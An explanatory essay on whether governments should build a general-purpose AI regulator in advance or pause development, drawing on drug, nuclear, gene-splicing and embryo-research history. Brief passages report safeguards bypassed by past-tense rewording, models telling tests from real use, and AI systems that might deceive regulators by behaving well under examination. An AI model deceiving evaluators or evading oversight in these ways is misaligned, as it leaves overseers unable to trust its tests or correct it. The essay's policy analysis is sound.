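# Setting up a safety regulator for general-purpose AI in advance, or pausing development

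## The two proposals and what each is meant to do

General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is software that can do many kinds of task, including writing text, producing images and operating a computer. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and some of the companies that build these systems have warned that later versions could cause severe harm, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by acting outside anyone's control. One of two competing proposals is to pause the development of AI systems above a stated level. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months, as The Conversation reported at the time. The other proposal is for governments to set up a regulator, a standing body with legal power over developers, before the systems become dangerous.

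*Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a written debate among forecasters and activists, reports that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant.

### Why its makers cannot list its uses or faults

Developers train a general-purpose model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A network of simulated neurons processes very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the output is wrong. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. The training target is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, the algorithm may reward a correct guess at the next word, while the developer hopes for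 accurate and helpful answers.

So faults appear in unexpected places. A safeguard that works in English can fail in a language that was rare in the training data, and researchers have bypassed safeguards just by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense.

Uses are just as hard to list. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly as models grew (some researchers dispute that the jumps are real). The range of possible tasks is so wide that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible. Abilities can also change after release. Customers retrain a model on their own data or connect it to a search engine, and users discovered that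 asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction.

In older safety-critical industries, a maker often has to meet a numerical threshold of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated number of tasks or hours in stated conditions. Assurance is the work of producing evidence of this kind and having outsiders check it. The evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances of this kind for general-purpose AI. That gap matters to both proposals because evidence of safety is needed for a regulator to approve a system or for a pause to end.

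### A pause and its four variables

A proposal for a pause has four blanks to fill in: what stops, above what threshold, for how long, and what ends it.

A pause usually stops training, the stage at which a developer makes a new model. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a pause in which states prohibit large training runs and restrict research that would weaken the limit, while people keep using existing systems.

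The threshold is most often an amount of computing power, or "compute", measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform during training. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, sets it at 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters, or any system likely to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A number like that is easy to write into a treaty, but it does not quite deliver a pause. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models below a compute limit, so the effect is closer to pacing, which slows progress without stopping it.

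*AI breakout time*, a post from September 2026, proposes setting the limit by time instead. The proposal is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. AI developers would have to stay far enough below dangerous capabilities that a skilled, well-equipped team would need two to three years to reach them. The author thinks the strongest current models are already too close, so the plan includes destroying some of their weights.

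Proposals for a pause differ most in how long it would last and how it would end. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a halt that begins only when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop related work too.

| Proposal | What stops | Threshold | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No fixed test of safety |
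| PauseAI | Training of general systems | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or expected capability above GPT-4 | Open, possibly for ever | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control |
| Finke | Training | A compute limit that the treaty sets | Five years, with a possible two more | Agreement on terms for resuming, or expiry |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Certain research and development | A failed set of evaluations | As long as the analysis takes | Adequate safety precautions |

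Finke notes that the question of how a pause would end has had little attention, and evaluates the options. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor indication of whether the risk has fallen. Progress in safety research is a much better indication, but governments would find it harder to agree that it had happened.

### A regulator and its powers

A regulator can compel developers to cooperate, whereas an institute that tests models or advises ministers has to rely on their goodwill. A regulator could be given powers to demand information, test systems, set standards, approve products, fine firms and stop a system.

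The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission several of these powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand information, with fines for false or incomplete answers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model.

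Safety standards can be written as broad principles or as specific rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. A frontier system is one at or near the highest capability so far. A rule would instead specify exactly how a developer must test for dangerous capabilities. Principles leave more to the judgement of the developer and the regulator, which matters when neither yet knows what the right test is.

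Approval regulation, or licensing, is the most far-reaching option. A firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even build it, until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft this way, and the Food and Drug Administration does the same for new drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the aircraft procedure to AI. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first need authorisation, based on its security measures and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer designs an experiment to test each one. The developer then runs the experiments, the regulator checks them, and a model that passes receives a document stating how the firm may deploy it. According to *Certified Safe*, the difficulties include writing a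 complete list of requirements and finding experiments that really show a model meets them. A developer might also use an unapproved model internally, where no sale would reveal it.

### Three meanings of "before systems become dangerous"

Supporters of setting up a regulator in advance want it in place before AI systems become dangerous. "Before AI systems become dangerous" can mean at least three things, and each implies a different deadline.

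"In advance" can mean before harm occurs. In that sense, it is already too late for some risks. Bengio and colleagues document that AI is used for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and that criminal and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks.

Setting up a regulator "in advance" can mean setting it up before a dangerous capability exists, so that rules are in force when the first model capable of severe harm appears. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not capable of escaping human control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

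"In advance" can also mean before anyone can measure the capability. The regulator then has to be operating while tests still cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one, so a clean test result is no reason to wait. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that some capabilities may appear only after a system is deployed.

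People date all three differently. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that three years after the first alarms, humans are still around and unemployment is only 4.3 per cent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. *AI breakout time* puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, one to two years from September 2026. PauseAI's threshold is a model from 2023. These sources disagree about which danger counts as well as how fast AI is progressing, so better forecasting would settle only part of the disagreement.

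### The argument for building the regulator first

As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can date the danger.
2. A regulator takes years to build.
3. A pause is blunt, hard to enforce and has no built-in way to end.
4. A standing body can stop one system and let others proceed.
5. Governments should therefore build the body first, before they need it.

Bengio and colleagues support the second premise by noting that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A government that waits for a clear sign of danger before it starts legislating will then need years to put a law in place.

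The third premise makes separate claims about a pause's bluntness, its enforcement and how it ends. On bluntness, supporters of the premise can point to an order that the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026, restricting foreigners' access to two of its strongest models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. On enforcement, a country or company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic itself backs a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries stop under the same conditions. On how a pause ends, Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none with specific criteria whose fulfilment would end the whole treaty. They mostly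 say how a dissatisfied state may leave. A pause with a fixed term ends on its set date, whether or not anyone has learned to make the systems safe.

The fourth premise is that a regulator can act more precisely than a pause. A recall under the EU's Article 93 applies to one model from one provider, so everyone else's work continues, as do the medical and scientific uses that a general halt might delay.

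### The argument for halting first

The opposing argument starts from the same uncertainty:

1. Nobody can date the danger, so it may arrive before the regulator does.
2. A new regulator may be weak, because the people who understand the technology work for the firms.
3. It may suffer regulatory capture, the bending of a regulator towards the interests of the firms it oversees.
4. A sufficiently capable system might deceive even a strong and honest regulator.
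5. Only a halt secures the time to build a body that works.
6. Governments should therefore halt development first.

Some people who don't want a halt also doubt that a regulator would be strong enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises public comments that questioned the government's technical expertise, including a few that were pessimistic about whether meaningful oversight was viable at all. A less common worry is that AI systems will deceive the regulator. *Pause For Thought* describes systems that behave well under examination in order to win approval, and others so powerful that they endanger people from inside the test environment, before they are approved. Someone who expects either kind of system would expect approval regulation to fail when it is most needed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that without a long moratorium researchers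 may not have time to work out how to make AI safe, and that governments should end it once they have good reason to believe that further development won't lead to catastrophe.

A little algebra shows where the two arguments part. Let *D* be the date at which systems become dangerous, *S* the date at which a government starts building its regulator, and *B* the years the building takes. The regulator is in time only if

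*S* + *B* ≤ *D*.

Since *D* is unknown, the main thing the government can do is make *S* early. A pause that delays dangerous systems by *P* years relaxes the condition to *S* + *B* ≤ *D* + *P*. If *D* is thought to be a decade away, the government can expect to meet the original condition by starting now. Someone who estimates *D* at two years and *B* at five would conclude that, even if the government starts now, it also needs a pause of at least three years.

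The value of *P* is disputed. Critics of a pause expect a "compute overhang", in which chips keep improving during the halt and developers then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually. If so, *P* would be shorter than the pause, and the jump would leave less chance to find and fix faults along the way. A pause also takes time to set up. The halt in *The Closing Window* depends on tracking chip production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips, and on checking that other states comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the means to enact such a pause as underdeveloped.

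### Ways to combine them

A government can adopt both proposals. In a regulatory pause, which *Pause For Thought* associates with David Manheim, development of frontier models stops until an agency exists to examine them, and the agency then approves small systems quickly. Finke's treaty takes a similar approach internationally, halting development for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for resuming.

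The regulator can also come first, with a pause held in reserve. It would be well placed to manage the conditional halt in *Coordinated Pausing*, since it could run the tests and decide when work resumes. The "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought* would last no longer than the leading developers' head start. It would begin just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, so someone would have to recognize when that point has come.

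ControlAI, another campaign group, proposes a third combination, in which a British regulator would license frontier developers and ban certain capabilities outright, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement.

Approval regulation can become a pause without anyone declaring one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission. Permission would require the developer to show that a run's risks are low enough, so if no developer could do this, all such runs would stop. PauseAI starts from a pause and proposes nearly the same arrangement. Its treaty would create an international agency to approve training runs and deployments, and would allow systems more powerful than GPT-4 only with a guarantee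 of safety.

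## How drugs, nuclear power, gene splicing and embryo research got their regulators

Governments have had to choose between halting a technology and regulating it before, and four of those cases bear on the dispute over AI: drugs, nuclear power, gene splicing and embryo research. In gene splicing, researchers stopped work before the government set rules. In nuclear power, the government had a regulator ready before there was an industry to regulate, and the regulator did badly.

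### Drugs in the United States

By the 1930s the United States already had a drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it had little power over new drugs. A 1906 law prohibited adulterated drugs and required some labelling, but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. *Part II* of the FDA's official history describes a bill to replace this law that spent five years in Congress.

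A mass poisoning in 1937 pushed the bill forward. That June, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. It did not run the few simple animal tests that would have revealed the danger. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

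The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work and recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the product only on a technicality. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so it was misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The Act required manufacturers to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not act on an application within 60 days, approval was automatic.

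In September 1960 a company in Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in many other countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann explains that Kelsey thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to rigorous clinical data, and sent the application back as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended. She did not yet know that thalidomide caused birth defects, which nobody established until late 1961. The company complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her decision, and withdrew the application in March 1962.

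Thalidomide is probably the best historical example of what a regulator can do that a pause cannot. The FDA held back one drug while others went on sale, and it did so without proof of danger because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe.

The protection was incomplete, however, because the company had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation". They passed it on to as many as 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. Swann counts about 17 affected births in the United States, about ten of them from this supposed trial. The FDA estimates that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 other countries.

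Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and had introduced a bill that the industry and the American Medical Association opposed. In July 1962 his staff gave the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*. President Kennedy signed the amendments that October. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, manufacturers now had to use well-controlled trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to report adverse events. The FDA had 180 days to review a drug, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had failed to object.

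In both 1938 and 1962, Congress gave the FDA new powers only after people had been hurt. The reformers of the 1930s and, later, Kefauver could not get their bills through without a disaster, but because they had already drafted them, Congress had something to pass when one came.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with a virus that carried tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that the work was safe, so he held off. By the summer of 1973 others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,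 1973-1980*.

On 26 July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to stop a narrow set of experiments. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write safety rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

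In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that gene-splicing research should go on under strict guidelines. The NIH guidelines, published in July 1976, matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). They also set levels of biological containment. At the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

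Legislators proposed various laws, but none passed. The NIH could still enforce its rules because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money. It could not do this to companies that funded their own research.

The full moratorium lasted about seven months. Unlike the treaties that Finke examined, it came with a way to end it, since the same researchers called for a conference to decide what should happen next. The moratorium gave them time to write rules before anyone ran the experiments that worried them most. No regulator could have done that in 1974, because there were no rules yet to enforce.

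Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that researchers have done hundreds of millions of experiments since the pause, with no documented hazard to public health. The sceptics of 1974, who thought the danger was imaginary, seem to have been right. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop research and later restart it, but it does little to show that stopping makes people safer.

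### Nuclear power

Congress gave the United States a nuclear regulator before the country had a nuclear power industry. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in 1946 by running a government monopoly on nuclear technology, which was used mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies, largely because it feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The AEC then had to make weapons, encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

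The law gave the Atomic Energy Commission ample power to refuse a reactor. A company needed a permit to build one and then a licence to run it, and a panel of outside experts reviewed each application. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers understood this design much less well than the usual water-cooled kind. The panel concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

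In June, while the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but thought that waiting for proper assurance "might delay a very important program".

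Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel's reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. Congressional staff also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

Manufacturers sold four nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. Companies were also designing reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts when they had experience of running only reactors of 200 megawatts or less.

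In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break as the ordinary coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive. But the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, partly because it was under pressure to issue licences faster. When the result became public, critics called for a halt to licensing and for the eleven operating plants to shut down.

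By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed, for different reasons, that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing, and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC, the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

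Walker is fairer to the Atomic Energy Commission than its critics were. The regulatory staff imposed many requirements against the industry's wishes and made cautious assumptions about accidents. But the commission lost the public's trust, and its approval lost much of its value as a result.

### Embryo research in Britain

Britain had almost no law on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, when Louise Brown became the first baby born through it. The objections were mostly moral. The Catholic Church, for instance, held that a person exists from conception. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and proposed that research on an embryo should stop 14 days after fertilisation. Some opponents wanted a moratorium instead.

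The Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* reports a talk in which Peter Braude, a doctor who campaigned for embryo research, described what happened next. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority without waiting for Parliament, and it inspected clinics and issued licences. Three days after the authority first met, the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill that would have banned embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons backed the bill by 238 votes to 66. Braude and other scientists briefed MPs through the night, and the bill's opponents spoke for so long that it ran out of time.

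The voluntary body carried on for six years while the government consulted and drafted legislation. Fear of another Powell bill probably helped keep clinics cooperative. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. During the debates, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first births after testing embryos for genetic disease, and Braude thinks this did much to win over doubters.

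The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over in 1991. Anyone who creates or uses an embryo outside the body without a licence commits a crime, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* gives a maximum sentence of ten years for breaches of the licensing rules. The authority has also licensed new kinds of treatment, such as mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a second woman's egg. Frank Dobson, a former health secretary, called the HFEA "remarkably effective", though in a lecture that the HFEA itself publicised.

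### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Before or after serious harm? | Did a pause come first? | What let the body refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Sulfanilamide deaths | After. The FDA existed but lacked the power | No | Companies had to show safety, but approval was automatic after 60 days | The FDA kept thalidomide off the market |
| US drugs, 1962 | Thalidomide | After, mostly abroad | No | No sale without the FDA's positive decision | Stronger evidence and longer reviews |
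| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Researchers' own warnings | Before. No serious harm has appeared | Yes, for about seven months and only for some experiments | Control of research money | Work resumed under NIH guidelines |
| US nuclear power, 1954–75 | Government's wish for a private industry | Before the industry existed | No | Permits and licences, which the AEC was reluctant to withhold | Congress split the agency |
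| British embryo research, 1984–91 | The first IVF birth and moral objections | Before. The dispute was mainly moral | No. Calls for one failed | Voluntary licences, then criminal law | Research and treatment continued under licence |

The AEC was set up earlier in its industry's development than the other bodies, and it had formal powers that the NIH never had, but it used them timidly because it was also responsible for making the industry grow. This suggests that giving an AI regulator a single purpose is at least as urgent as opening it early.

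### How far AI resembles them

The ITU's *AI Governance Day* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which need approval before sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison with drugs in more detail, asking what makes approval regulation work for drugs and whether frontier AI has the same features.

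AI best fits the pattern of these earlier cases in its number of developers and cost of entry. Training a frontier model is increasingly expensive and takes place in large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power can detect it. A regulator might therefore have only a few firms to watch. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this could change if cheaper methods let smaller organisations build such models or alter existing ones. AI also has no equivalent of the NIH's control over funding, since frontier developers do not depend on a single public funder.

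The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to defining the product. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of them. Customers can alter an AI model after its release, so the regulator would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new product. Thieves could also copy and use a model that was never released, whereas a drug that fails its trials is harmless on the shelf. British embryo law's 14-day limit is unusually easy to apply, because it only requires counting days. A limit on training compute is almost as easy to measure, but it is a much less reliable guide to what the model can do.

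Testing AI is even harder. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong, and they have decades of data from which to estimate the probability of harms such as liver damage. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits on failure. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can yet list all the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone estimate the probability of each. Testers also tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

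But comparing AI testing with today's FDA is a little unfair. The evidence for thalidomide that Kelsey received in 1960 was poor, and the randomised, double-blind trial became the standard requirement only after the 1962 law. The AEC licensed reactors when, according to the chairman of its expert panel, deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". A regulator can evidently start work before good tests exist, but it cannot produce them just by asking. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and cancer research.

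Drug companies do not always complete required follow-up studies. Of 85 such studies for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, only 26 were complete five years later.

Gene splicing differs most from AI in its commercial stakes. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the technique had no practical application yet. Stanford University had applied for a patent a few months earlier, so some people expected to make money, but nobody had products to withdraw. AI has both strong economic interests and entrenched opponents, and Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work again where either was present.

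Nuclear power is the closer match to general-purpose AI, because the government feared losing a race to foreign rivals and companies scaled up their designs faster than the regulator could study them.

Commercial interest can also help a regulator. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have an incentive to keep a good relationship with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers release new models often and would have the same incentive, provided the regulator could reject a model.

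### Hindsight and the cost of caution

People choose these examples knowing how they turned out. When scientists and historians gathered in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, one of them told Michigan Public (2025) that the original conference had become a "mythical sort of event". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) found that the anniversary meeting covered too many subjects to have a single, focused debate like the one in 1975. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on Asilomar's legacy, argues that letting scientists govern themselves won public acquiescence for a while but created distrust in the long run.

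The thalidomide story has a similar bias, because a reviewer who holds back a harmful drug becomes famous, while few people hear of a useful drug that arrived late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It is advocacy against licensing AI, and it does not weigh that figure against the lives the FDA saved by refusing dangerous drugs. Its explanation for the delays is still plausible: the public blames officials when a drug injures people but hardly ever when one is late.

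Delay would become a problem sooner for an AI regulator than for a drug regulator. According to the same essay, a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas an AI model is often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. The AEC's reviews in 1970, which one utility executive likened to the Spanish Inquisition, took longer than an AI model often lasts.

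## Why regulating early and regulating late both go wrong

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's experts knew too little about a new type of reactor to judge it. By 1970 they knew more, but companies were designing reactors faster than the agency could review them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

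### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that this rarely happens. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify the change. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

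Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge's main example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but many other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

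Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can never prove a decision right, and can only look for its errors and correct them. So he did not think that better forecasting would help. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, in which people can discover a mistake quickly and easily, and the mistake does little damage and is easy to undo. Publishing a model's weights does badly by this standard, because nobody can call back the copies. A short pause does fairly well, provided it actually ends.

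Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected the rest of Collingridge's advice. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has gone the other way, with a handful of developers training models in enormous data centres.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending on it. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution from cars could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible solution. Croy concludes that predictability is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in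 1908. Frontier AI in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two, since each new model resembles earlier ones that millions of people have used.

The dilemma has also turned out to be less severe than it sounds. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often managed well when either knowledge or control was strong. Cars emitted familiar pollutants, so regulators knew what to limit, although they started only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. With nuclear power, which Collingridge thought was the clearest case of his dilemma, regulators knew little about rare accidents but had strong control. This was because there were few plants, engineers could build in several layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle.

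Parson finds the record worse where the harm arose in a way that was new to scientists, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, or where it depended on how people used a product, as with smartphones. The record was also worse for technologies with vague boundaries, among which Parson includes AI. But frontier AI, like nuclear power, depends on a few large facilities, so regulators will likely find it easier to control a model during training than after millions of customers have found their own uses for it.

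### Why legislatures fall behind

Lawyers have a related idea, the "pacing problem", the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, trace it partly to laws written as if circumstances would not change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to the existing limit on ozone, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had to revise that limit periodically under the same law. When the agency did so in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense.

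Legal institutions have also become slower. A legislature can deal with only a few issues in any session, and it often acts only after a crisis, as Congress did on drugs in 1938 and 1962. It may then leave the subject alone for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule that will survive in court. Courts are slow too. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust decision, the appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

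Meanwhile, the technology gains defenders. Just over a year after ChatGPT's release, The Fulcrum, a political commentary site, observed that lawyers, students and businesses were already relying on such tools, and that any attempt to regulate them would meet a growing number of paid advocates. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, though it happened over decades in the case of the car.

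Wallach and Marchant conclude that ordinary lawmaking will produce either no regulation or bad regulation, because rushed rules will probably be obsolete as soon as they are enacted. Marchant therefore prefers "soft law" (codes, standards and guidelines that nobody can enforce in court) in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, but admits that it is only the least bad choice. Thierer (2022) also calls it second best in *Governing Emerging Technology*.

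Soft law can be quick, but nobody has to obey it. In the clearest success from the previous section, British fertility clinics cooperated with a voluntary licensing body under the threat that Parliament might ban embryo research altogether.

### Building the body before the rules

Marchant's remedies for the pacing problem also include independent institutions devoted to one issue, compulsory reviews, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The proposal to build an AI regulator in advance combines these. The government decides now what powers the regulator has, who works there and what access they get to developers' models and records, but leaves most of the rules until there is evidence to base them on.

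Setting up a regulator in advance is an attempt to get around Collingridge's dilemma by splitting the decision in two. The government takes control while that is still easy, and the regulator then uses its access to learn what the rules should be. If a rule is wrong, the regulator can change it without waiting for the legislature. Winter and Bullock argue for something similar in *Radical Optionality*, on the assumption that AI could transform society. They present building the capacity to govern as sensible for optimists and pessimists alike, because the stakes are high and nobody knows what will happen.

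Parson supports the same approach for poorly understood risks. Governments would have to accept some controls before knowing exactly which ones they need, and be able to tighten or loosen them later. They would also have to give technical experts more authority, including some say over what the rules cover. Parson acknowledges that unelected officials would then make choices that now belong to legislators, and that the firms they regulate might have less chance to challenge those choices.

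A regulator set up in advance can fail because the government gives it the wrong scope. Parson notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, because the science moved outside the legal definitions. An AI regulator with power only over training runs above a compute threshold would have the same problem as smaller runs produced more capable models. The obvious solution is to let the regulator change its own scope, but no other power would make it harder to hold to account.

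The regulator may also lock in bad rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed requirements for a new technology can fix early assumptions in law. This happened in American food law in 1958, when Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, thinking such substances were rare. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that nearly every food contained traces of some of them. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts would not let them because Congress had written the ban into the statute. Congress did not update the law until 1996.

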